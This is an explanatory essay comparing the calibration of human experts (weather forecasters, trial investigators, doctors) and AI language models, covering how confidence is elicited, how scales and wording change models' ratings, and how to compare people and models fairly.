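Listeners can at least learn a person's habit of expressing confidence if it is stable. In *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025) tested how many answers are needed to estimate that habit reliably. They used 103 studies with 6,000 participants from the Confidence Database, a shared collection of confidence experiments, repeatedly drawing samples of the answers and checking how consistent the estimates were. The reliability of a person's average confidence levelled off after about 50 answers, whatever the design of the task. Average confidence was also more stable than accuracy.

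*Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a similar result for 3,388 people who each answered 100 questions in a game. The researchers split each person's answers into two halves and compared the average confidence of each half. The correlation across people was 0.90 with 40 answers and 0.97 with all 100. Bouleau and colleagues treat their own figures as an upper limit, because consistent answers within a task don't prove that the task measures a lasting trait.

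Fifty answers are enough to learn that Ben's numbers run high, but not to learn what his 80% is worth. If he spreads 50 answers evenly over six levels, from 50% to 100%, only about eight of them are at 80%. With a true hit rate of 80%, the standard error of the observed one would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 8) = 0.14

or 14 percentage points, so anything from five to eight right answers would be unremarkable. To tell a true hit rate of 80% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence, a hospital would need about 150 answers at that level from each doctor. Few doctors have a record like that for a single disease.

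Discrimination, or how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, is even harder to measure. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures of it. All 17 gave very similar results for two halves of the same person's data, but most gave inconsistent results when the same person was tested again. Many also depended strongly on how well people did the task. Shekhar and Rahnev had earlier found this dependence for the AUROC, so a difference in AUROC between two people may partly reflect a difference in how much they know.

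### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters have the best-known calibration record of any profession. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, argued that each weather prediction should come with a number. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research and reported that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and that most other people were not. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from American programs that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The forecasts that Brier tabulated in 1950 had been much less reliable.

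Murphy and Winkler (1992), in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, found that the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in sharpness and discrimination.

The largest comparison is *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), which checked almost 13 million rain forecasts for 734 places in the United States. The National Weather Service and two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, made the forecasts between November 2008 and October 2010. In the warm half of the year, the Weather Service's day-ahead forecasts of 10% and 90% were well calibrated, and those of 20% and 30% were very close. Its forecasts between 40% and 80% were about 5 points too low. Bickel and colleagues attribute some of the error to rounding, because a published 40% may stand for anything from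 40% to 50%. Most of the Weather Service's probability levels failed their strict statistical test, but a test on hundreds of thousands of forecasts can detect even a small error.

The Weather Channel's numbers were odder. When it gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it said 80%. It also avoided saying 50%, because it believed people would think the forecasters didn't know. But it rained in only about 22% of the daytime periods in the study, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual.

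An earlier study, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), found that the meaning of the company's numbers depended on how far ahead it was forecasting. Same-day forecasts of 40% or more, except 100%, roughly matched how often it rained, but rain followed same-day forecasts of 20% only 5.5% of the time. Nine days ahead, the company most often forecast 0% or 60%, but it rained between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the forecast was. A forecast of 60% on the company's website therefore meant about a 60% chance of rain for the same day, but no more than about 32% for nine days ahead.

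A forecaster's track record can also go out of date. The Weather Channel's three-day forecasts averaged about 3 percentage points above the actual frequency of rain in the 2004–2006 data, but 2 to 3 points below it in the 2008–2010 data. The studies covered different places, which may explain some of the change, but correcting the later forecasts using the earlier record would have made them worse on average.

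The providers were forecasting different events. The Weather Channel and the National Weather Service gave the chance of rain during a 12-hour period, while CustomWeather gave it for the full 24 hours. It rained in 31% of the 24-hour periods, so a 30% forecast from CustomWeather was about average, but the same forecast from The Weather Channel meant that rain was more likely than usual.

### Experts with less practice at forecasting

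Experts can know a field well and still give unreliable numbers. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared the predictions of principal investigators, the researchers who lead trials, with the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Average predicted chance | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trial achieves its main result | 59.6% | 43.3% |
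| Trial recruits enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Trial closes on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators' forecasts of whether trials would close on time had a Brier score of 0.52, about twice as bad as forecasting 50% for every trial. Forecasting the overall frequency of on-time closing for every trial would have scored 0.14. Their forecasts of the main result had an AUROC of 0.77, so they could still help a funder rank trials.

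Cancer researchers also did badly when they predicted whether five laboratory studies would replicate, according to *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* None of the studies replicated, so a forecaster's Brier score is the average of their squared forecasts. The researchers' average score was 0.55 for whether the repeat experiment would give a statistically significant result, the same as if they had always said 74%. For whether the repeat would find an effect of similar size, their average score was 0.26, the same as if they had always said 51%.

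This is weaker evidence of general overconfidence than it looks. When none of the five studies replicates, a forecaster who gives each a 40% chance looks overconfident, even if 40% of such studies do replicate. Collecting hundreds of forecasts doesn't solve this problem, because they are all about the same five outcomes. A fairer test would need many more studies.

Forecasting tournaments do better in this respect. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at predicting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how one group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from around the world and found several strategies that improved their forecasts. The organizers scored everyone with the Brier rule, which gave forecasters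 a reason to report what they believed.

A similar crowd that forecast disease outbreaks was well calibrated as a whole. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports an average squared gap of 0.0015 between the stated probability and the frequency of the outcome, with forecasts grouped into 5-point steps. The square root is 0.039, so the typical gap was about 4 percentage points. But a result for the whole crowd can hide some forecasters who are overconfident and others who are underconfident.

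A good tournament record also does not guarantee good forecasts inside an intelligence agency. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that methods that work in a tournament may work less well in practice, and urges agencies to run their own rigorous trials. To know what an analyst's 80% means, an agency needs that analyst's record on the kind of question it asks.

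### Feedback, base rates and incentives

Weather forecasters predict the same kind of event every day and find out a day or so later what happened, while someone who runs clinical trials may complete only a handful in a career and wait years for each result. Comparing professions gives only suggestive evidence that this difference explains the forecasters' better record. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that weather forecasters also did well with temperatures, but could not tell whether training, experience, special instructions or the nature of temperature forecasts was responsible.

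Practice can improve calibration, but mostly on the kind of question people practiced. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that as few as three training sessions improved people's calibration, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training began. Because the improvement transfers so little, a forecaster's good record with rain is not much reason to trust her 80% forecast about an election.

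Base rates may matter as much as feedback. Someone who always states the base rate is calibrated, like forecaster A, even if they can't tell one day from another. Adjusting away from the base rate can introduce errors, but a forecaster who starts from it is unlikely to be off by 59 points, as the trial investigators were in predicting on-time closing. They could have avoided most of that error by looking up how often earlier trials had closed on time. Lawyers judging an unusual case or analysts judging a new regime have no base rate like this to look up.

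Incentives can distort stated probabilities even when feedback is excellent. Like the National Weather Service, the Weather Channel could learn every evening whether it had rained, but it still chose to avoid forecasting a 50% chance. An adviser who is penalized more for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm, or who needs money for a project, has a similar reason to misstate the probability. A reader who sees only the published number can't tell a mistaken belief from a deliberate misstatement, though a long record will reveal their combined effect.

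Sometimes the number comes from a program rather than from a person's judgment. Bickel and Kim learned that the company's meteorologists set the chance of rain only indirectly. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the percentage to fit. The program counted every forecast up to 29% as dry. The researchers suspect that it treated all of those forecasts as nearly equivalent, which could explain why rain so seldom followed a same-day "20%". The meteorologists may have known that rain was unlikely.

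### Hard questions, easy questions

An agent's calibration also seems to depend on how hard the questions are. Psychologists often test it with questions such as "Which country has the larger population, Finland or Zambia?" People choose an answer and give their confidence from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. They tend to be overconfident on sets of questions where they get less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

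Many psychologists have taken overconfidence on hard questions as a sign of biased judgment. For example, someone choosing between Zambia and Finland as the answer may lean towards Zambia, search their memory for facts that favor it, and stop before thinking of any that favor Finland. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that for general-knowledge questions this overconfidence comes mostly from the choice of questions and from random error.

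They argue that people who write quizzes look for questions with surprising answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues had earlier given the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Most people associate potatoes with Ireland, and similar associations serve them well on ordinary questions, but here the association leads them to be confident in the wrong answer. A test full of such questions makes sensible people look overconfident. Researchers can avoid this by defining a whole population, such as all the countries of the world, and drawing the questions from it at random.

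Juslin and colleagues collected 95 sets of results from studies with selected questions and 35 from studies with randomly drawn ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got only 64% of the selected questions right, compared with 72% of the randomly drawn ones. They were therefore overconfident by 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the randomly drawn ones.

Two other psychologists, Griffin and Tversky, had already objected that the random questions in earlier studies of this kind were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference in overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared hard sets of selected and random questions on which people got the same share right, 65% on average. People were overconfident by 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. The choice of questions evidently matters beyond its effect on difficulty,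 but random selection doesn't make people perfectly calibrated on hard questions.

Random error can account for some of those 5 points in three ways. One is that answers at the ends of the scale can only err in one direction. People who are guessing should say 50%, so any error raises their answer, and people who are certain should say 100%, so any error lowers it. Random error therefore produces overconfidence on very hard tests and underconfidence on very easy ones, even if the underlying judgments are unbiased.

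The researchers also use accuracy twice, once to decide how hard a test is and again to calculate overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. As a result, luck alone can produce a hard-easy effect. Suppose people state 75% confidence on four tests and would get 75% right on each in the long run, but happen to get 80% right on two of them and 70% on the other two. The tests with 70% now look harder and show 5 points of overconfidence, while the tests with 80% look easier and show 5 points of underconfidence.

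Finally, confidence and accuracy are only loosely related. When researchers select the tests with the lowest accuracy, average confidence on those tests is usually not as low. Similarly, the children of very short parents are usually not as short as their parents. This regression towards the average again makes people look overconfident where accuracy is low.

Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 sets of results from their own laboratory for the errors caused by the ends of the scale and the double use of accuracy. Before the correction, overconfidence was about 6 points higher on a test where people got 10 points fewer right, and after it, about 2 points higher. They describe the effect as nearly eliminated, but the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from slightly below zero to almost 5 points, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

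Their case is strong for two-choice trivia. They found no study with randomly drawn questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident, although a general bias toward overconfidence would predict such results. But they left out questions on which people had professional experience, and overconfidence in other kinds of judgment is harder to explain away. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that when researchers asked people for ranges that should contain the true value of a quantity 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside. Slips can make a range somewhat too narrow, but only very large ones would produce that many misses.

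The dispute matters when comparing agents who find the same test unequally hard. Juslin and colleagues estimated the typical size of people's slips and calculated how much apparent overconfidence or underconfidence the ends of the scale would produce by themselves. An agent who gets 50% right would appear overconfident by about 6 points, and one who gets everything right would appear underconfident by about 6. If a person gets 50% right and an AI model that makes similar slips gets everything right, their calibration will seem to differ by about 12 points although neither is biased.

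### A doctor's 80% beside a model's

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether model X's 80% can count for as much as a doctor's. If it compares the model only with the pooled record of all its doctors, the model may match the staff average without matching any individual doctor. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out in 1976 that calibration is a property of individuals, and that grouping people to get enough data can hide the differences between them.

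The choice of cases can mislead the hospital just as badly. Teaching files tend to hold memorable cases, including pneumonias that experienced doctors missed. The doctors will look overconfident on such a file for the same reason that people do on the potato question, but the model may not, because it makes different mistakes. A file of cases that an earlier version of the model got wrong could reverse the result. The hospital would do better to draw cases at random from its own patients, and to draw a new sample when its mix of patients changes.

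The hit rate of "a human expert's 80%" is undefined unless we specify the expert, the kind of case and the period. If a hospital has 150 diagnoses that a radiologist made with 80% confidence, all from the ward where she and the model will work, it can begin to judge whether her 80% and the model's mean the same thing there.

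## How much does the answer depend on how confidence is asked for?

A hospital can use a record of 150 diagnoses to estimate how often a radiologist is right when she reports 80% confidence on a particular form. If the hospital changes the form, her numbers may change even though her knowledge hasn't. Researchers call the way of asking for confidence the elicitation format, which includes the scale, its end points, the wording, and whether the rating comes with the answer or after it. The format can make the same people look well calibrated or badly overconfident. It also changes AI models' numbers, though not necessarily in the same way.

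### Three ways to ask about one belief

Suppose a researcher wants to test what people believe about Burma's population. She can ask whether Burma or Nepal has more people, and how sure they are of their choice on a scale from 50% to 100%. She can ask how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that Burma has more than 10 million people. Or she can ask for the smallest range that they are 90% sure contains the true figure. People would use the same knowledge for all three questions, so she might expect the same degree of overconfidence each time.

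How overconfident people appear depends heavily on how they are asked, which psychologists call format dependence. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reproduces earlier results for all three formats. Overconfidence was close to zero when people chose between two answers and rated their confidence on a 50–100% scale, slight when they used a 0–100% scale, and extreme when they had to produce a range. Even when people give ranges they are 100% sure of, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside. The same people can therefore be well calibrated on two-choice trivia and still give the far too narrow ranges that Lichtenstein and colleagues described.

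### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Hansson and colleagues explain the narrow ranges by what they call naive sampling. In their account, people handle the facts they remember without bias, but treat a few remembered examples as if they were the whole population. It works in three steps:

1. Someone who doesn't know Burma's population thinks of a group it belongs to, such as Asian countries.
2. They recall a few members of the group whose populations they do know.
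3. They assume that the whole group is spread out like those few examples, and read their answer off the examples.

Suppose the person recalls three countries at random, and gives the smallest and largest of the three populations as the ends of a 100% range. Now line up the three countries and Burma by population. If Burma is a typical member of the group, it is equally likely to be in any of the four places. In the first place or the last it lies outside the range, so the range contains the true figure only half the time. With n examples, the chance is

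(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

which is still only 75% with seven examples. When Hansson and colleagues simulated the process with 188 real countries, three examples again produced 100% ranges that were right about half the time.

Ranges stated with lower confidence have the same problem. If the populations follow a bell curve and someone recalls four examples, the middle half of the examples covers only 39% of the group on average, because small samples tend to understate how spread out a group is. The four examples may also be too large or too small as a set, which lowers the figure to 34%, so someone who produces a 50% range this way will be right about a third of the time.

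Judging a range that somebody else has set is much easier. A second person recalls three countries and checks what fraction fall inside the range. That fraction varies from person to person, but on average it matches the share of the whole group that lies inside, because a small sample makes an estimate of a proportion noisy without pushing it up or down. If half of all Asian countries fall inside the range, people will say 50% on average.

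To test this, Hansson and colleagues had 20 students each set 50%, 75% and 100% ranges for the populations of 120 countries. Another 20 students judged how likely those ranges were to contain the true figures. These judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the students who had set the ranges. When the judges then set their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group, presumably because the task had changed rather than their knowledge of geography.

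The theory predicts almost no overconfidence among the judges, but they were overconfident by 10 points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that this is because different people recall some of the same examples. If everyone thinks of China, India and Japan, the judge's examples will fall inside the range because the same countries set its ends. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two later experiments in which judging the ranges "almost abolished" the overconfidence that people showed when producing them.

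### Making people consider every possibility

A different remedy makes people consider values they would otherwise ignore. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all the possible answers into bands, such as 40–49°F and 50–59°F, and had people give each band a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. The researchers then built a 90% range for each person by starting with the most likely band and adding its neighbours.

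| Question | Ordinary 90% ranges that were right | 90% ranges built from bands that were right |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh in a month's time | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington in a month's time | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The temperature results have the same weakness as the cancer researchers' forecasts, because everyone in each experiment was forecasting nearly the same weather. The third experiment, in which 334 people answered questions about 16 presidents, deserves more weight. The bands made people's ranges twice as wide, 36 years instead of 18, which better reflected their uncertainty, but the middle of the range was no closer to the true year.

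The width of the bands can also influence the answer. In the Washington experiment, people who saw 10 bands gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average, and people who saw 20 narrower bands gave some to 6.4. The second group's ranges were narrower overall, even though they used more bands.

People who started with the bands also gave wider ordinary ranges afterwards, averaging 21 years compared with 16 for people who started with ordinary ranges. Haran and colleagues describe an earlier method, tried by Winman and colleagues, that shows a person narrower or wider ranges until they judge one to have, say, a 90% chance of being right. This reduced overconfidence, but the ordinary ranges the same people gave later were as narrow as ever. Haran and colleagues take the lasting effect of the bands as a sign that the bands change how people think about a question, not only how they report their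 answers. In a comparison of formats, the first format a person uses can therefore affect their answers in the next.

Language models also produce ranges that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for rough numerical estimates with 99% ranges, and the ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average. Their explanation, which resembles naive sampling, is that the models behave as if they drew their estimates from the middle of a distribution and ignored its tails. But the questions differed from those in the human studies, so the 65% doesn't show whether models set better or worse ranges than people.

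### Changing the scale for models

Most studies of language models ask for confidence from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether the choice of scale matters. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for a whole-number confidence rating after each answer. Each prompt defined the lowest number as "no confidence at all" and the highest as "absolute certainty". Dai and Wang then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so that 15 out of 20 counted as 0.75.

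They first varied the length of the scale and added a seventh model for this test. The table shows their efficiency ratio, which is meant to be 1 when a model's confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. It also shows the expected calibration error, averaged over the six main models.

| Scale | Efficiency ratio, GPT-5.2 | Efficiency ratio, average of seven models | Calibration error, average of six models |
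|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point from scale to scale, so the models weren't just answering better. For GPT-5.2, the 0–20 scale had the same small advantage when Dai and Wang made the model's output more random, told it to act as a calibrated forecaster, or reversed the meaning of the end points.

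A 0–20 scale might work better than a 0–100 scale because models tend to give round numbers, and most ratings on the 0–100 scale were values such as 90, 95 and 100. On the general-knowledge questions, 94% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five, compared with 61% on the 0–20 scale. Its ratings were about as varied as if it had used three levels equally often on the 0–100 scale and seven on the 0–20 scale.

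Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 made every model perform worse. The models kept their ratings close to the top instead of spreading them over the whole range from 60 to 100, as the instructions called for. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and only about 3 points on the 60–100 scale. Its efficiency ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

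Dai and Wang also tried unusual ranges to see whether the models would still favor round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings, although they are only 15 of the 74 possible values. The models did worse on a scale from 3 to 38. Depending on the model, 9% to 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the range, and GPT-5.2's ratio dropped to 0.72. Even replacing 100 with 97 as the top of the scale slightly lowered every model's ratio.

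### What the efficiency ratio measures

These ratios need care, because Dai and Wang calculate them in an unusual way. The idea comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory. In a memory test, people say whether they have seen each item before. If H is the share of old items they call "old", and F is the share of new items they call "old", their sensitivity is

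d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a distance along a bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 50%, for example, d′ is about 1. This number depends only on people's answers. A second number, meta-d′, describes how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, in the same units. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of what people used to answer also reached their confidence ratings.

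The formulas in Dai and Wang's paper compute both numbers from confidence. H is the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off, and F is the share of wrong answers above it. The formulas for the two numbers differ only in the cut-off. If confidence in right answers and in wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, the result would be the same at every cut-off, so the ratio would be 1 whether the model's confidence ratings were excellent or poor. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that its confidence captured 95% of what it knew.

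The cut-offs used for meta-d′ also fall at different ratings on different scales. One cut-off is 0.9 after conversion, so "high confidence" means 91 or more on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, 10 on the 0–10 scale, and 97 or more on the 60–100 scale. A model that always wrote 95 when fairly sure would count as highly confident on the 0–100 scale but not on the 60–100 scale. This shift may cause some of the damage from raising the scale's minimum, though the crowding of ratings near the top doesn't depend on any cut-off.

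The AUROC would be a cleaner test because it uses no cut-off, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale. The lower calibration error on the 0–20 scale is some independent support for that scale, but that measure treats "no confidence at all" as a 0% chance of being right, while a model guessing among four options will be right 25% of the time. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the scale changes how models report their confidence, and weaker evidence that 0–20 is the best scale. *I-CALM* (2026) also tried a 0–20 scale, with GPT-4o mini, but used 0–1 for its other experiments.

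The best scale for people may differ from the best scale for models. Dai and Wang cite questionnaire research that found five to seven categories work best for human respondents, who can tire of making fine distinctions. A researcher who gives everyone a seven-point scale may therefore put the models at a disadvantage by using a scale that suits people.

### Changing the words of the request

The wording can matter even when the scale stays the same. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tried seven ways of asking models how sure they were of an answer. Three asked for a probability (from 0 to 1, 0% to 100%, or 0 to 10), two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked for a phrase such as "highly likely". After conversion to a common scale, a model's ratings varied by about 9 percentage points (the average standard deviation) across the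 seven versions. When they instead reworded the instruction to answer the question, and the model gave an equivalent answer, its confidence varied by only 1.4 points.

Some of the 9 points come from converting phrases into numbers with a table based on a survey of people, and the models may not mean the same things by those phrases. The models' ratings agreed better when only the scale or keyword changed than when numbers were compared with phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were less consistent than larger ones.

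A small average change in confidence can also hide very large individual changes. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, a Mistral model had to name the element with the symbol Ti. It gave equivalent answers to ten rewordings of the instruction, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% the other five. Consistency is not a merit, however, if a model states 95% confidence for every question. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence changed little even when a model gave an answer with a different meaning, which suggests that some of the consistency is of this kind.

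Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared two ways of asking five small models for their confidence. One prompt asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, "e.g. 0.8". The other asked "How confident are you in your answer?" and asked for a percentage, "e.g., 75%". On a set of hard ten-choice questions, every model was very overconfident with both prompts.

| Model | Overconfidence, decimal | Overconfidence, percentage |
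|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 points | 77 points |
| Mistral-7B | 71 points | 70 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67 points | 65 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 61 points | 70 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 points | 32 points |

How the models rank on overconfidence depends on the format requested. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B are almost equally overconfident when asked for a decimal, but 38 points apart when asked for a percentage. Llama's result for percentages is uncertain because it comes from only one of the three versions of the question prompt. In the other two, more than a fifth of its replies contained no usable number.

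Such missing ratings can distort a comparison by themselves. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B gave a usable decimal rating for only 0.2% of its answers with one wording of the question prompt, but for at least 94% with three others. If researchers drop the unusable replies, the calibration figure describes only the answers where the model followed the instructions. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the share of usable ratings for each prompt and repeating any result with at least two differently structured requests.

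### Before, with or after the answer

Asking for confidence before or after the answer can change what the number means. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before answering is the chance that the model will solve the problem, whereas confidence stated afterwards is the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 7 out of 10 attempts. Its confidence beforehand should be 70% every time. Afterwards, it may give 90% for attempts that seem to have gone well and 40% for those that seem to have gone badly. Both sets of numbers can be perfectly calibrated, but those given afterwards are more informative because they separate the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

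*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the confidence that a range of models stated before and after answering. In nearly all the tests, confidence stated after the answer was better calibrated and better predicted which answers were right. The improvements were generally modest and were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem presumably reveals most about its difficulty.

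It also matters whether a model states its confidence in the same reply as its answer or in a later one. The best-known early comparison is *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 was better calibrated when it gave an answer and a probability together than when it gave the probability in a second turn. Its calibration error was 0.07 rather than 0.13 on trivia questions, and 0.23 rather than 0.34 on science questions. This doesn't contradict the newer finding, which is about ratings given before the answer versus after it.

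Tian and colleagues also applied the idea from psychology that considering other answers reduces overconfidence. When GPT-3.5 had to list four guesses with a probability for each, its calibration error on the science questions fell from 0.23 to 0.07. Haran and colleagues' bands work in much the same way for people. Other early results were less favorable to stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among several sampled answers to be a better guide than the model's stated confidence.

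The wording can also signal whose answer the model is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared a model's confidence in its own answers and in a user's, using prompts that asked about "your answer" or "the answer". Changing "your" to "the" looks harmless, but it may come with a change in confidence.

### Reading the model's internal probabilities instead

Instead of asking a model for its confidence, a researcher can use the probability that the model's output layer gives to the text of its answer. This token probability also depends on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts, using five models and four sets of questions. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally asked for an answer and a confidence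 rating.

The context also changed how well the token probability separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, while the AUROC of the models' stated confidence was 0.70. Stated confidence therefore looked like the better guide when the bare question was used, but the worse one when the original prompt was used. This reversal was too clear to be noise in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

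### How to compare people and models fairly

A comparison that uses different formats for people and models can create a difference between them or hide one. Suppose their true results were as follows:

| Format | People's overconfidence | Model's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers, 50–100% scale | 1 point | 10 points |
| Produce a 90% range | 35 points | 30 points |

In an invented example, a researcher who asks people for ranges and gives a model two-choice questions finds the model less overconfident by 25 points. With two-choice questions for both, people are less overconfident by 9 points, and with ranges for both, the model is less overconfident by 5. People's overconfidence really does differ greatly between the two formats.

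A fair design therefore gives people and models the same questions, drawn in the same way, and asks for the same kind of answer. Both should rate their own answers at the same point, whether before, while or after giving them. The instructions should define the ends of the scale in terms of being right. On a two-choice question, for example, 50% means a pure guess. If researchers tell people that a scoring rule will reward honest probabilities, they should tell the model too. They should also decide in advance how to handle missing or unusable ratings, and apply the same rule to people and models.

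A study should vary both the scale and the wording. With at least two of each, the researcher can calculate the difference in overconfidence between people and the model for every format. If the model is about 10 points more overconfident in all of them, that is good evidence that the model and people really differ. If the sign of the difference changes between formats, as in the table, no single figure can describe how people and the model compare.

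Researchers should assign the formats to people at random, because people remember earlier questions and one format can influence the next. A model can answer the same question in every format if each attempt starts in a new conversation.

Asking people and models for confidence in the same words can still put one side at a disadvantage. Psychologists often use a 50–100% scale because people do well on it, but that scale doesn't start at 0, and Dai and Wang's models did badly when the lowest allowed answer was raised to 60. Dai and Wang didn't test a 50–100% scale on two-choice questions, so the result may not hold there. Researchers could add a second comparison in which people and models each use the format that suits them best. The researchers would have to choose those formats on practice questions, because choosing them from the test results would favor whichever side had tried more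 formats.

A hospital has a simpler task than a researcher who wants to compare people and models in general, because it only needs to test the doctor and the model with the form they will use. But if that form changes from percentages to a 0–20 scale, multiplying the old ratings by 0.2 won't preserve their meaning, so the hospital will have to check both the doctor's and the model's hit rates again.

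## Does the same number from different AI models carry the same information?

Suppose the hospital settles on one form and gives it to two AI models, with the same X-ray, the same instructions and the same scale from 0 to 100. One answers "pneumonia, 100" and the other "bronchitis, 95". Whether the hospital should follow the first because its number is higher depends on how often each model is right when it gives its number, and models differ in this even when the request is identical.

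### Favourite numbers

For each of the six main models that Dai and Wang tested on the ordinary 0–100 scale, three values made up between 78% and 92% of the ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and the most common values differed between models.

| Model | Favourite rating | Share of its ratings | How often it was right at that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
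| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% |

According to these figures, a 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro is right less often than a 95 from GPT-5.2, and no more often than a 90 from Llama 4 Maverick. The gap with GPT-5.2 appeared in all three sets of questions (general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions). A hospital that always followed whichever of Gemini and GPT-5.2 was more confident would tend to follow the less reliable one. But these hit rates cover all the answers each model gave at that confidence level. Both rates would be lower on cases where the models disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong.

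### Figures that don't fit together

Dai and Wang's results for Gemini are hard to reconcile. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and on 78% of all its answers, so a rating of 100 gives almost no information about whether an answer is right. Yet Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which would mean its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

Both can't be true of a single set of answers. Let R be the share of Gemini's right answers that it rated 100, and W the share of its wrong answers that it rated 100. No rating is higher than 100, so a right answer can at best tie with a wrong answer rated 100, and a tie counts half. Even if Gemini's other ratings sorted the remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC could be no higher than

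1 − W + RW/2

The published figures give R = 0.69 and W = 0.65, so the limit is 0.57.

The reported AUROC of 0.79 is too high even when the limit is calculated separately for each of the three sets of questions, which gives 0.58, 0.63 and 0.64. The separate calculation matters because the reported figure is an average over the sets, and pooling them can hide how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within each set. Qwen3-30B's reported AUROC of 0.74 is also above its average limit of 0.69, so at least some of the published numbers must be wrong.

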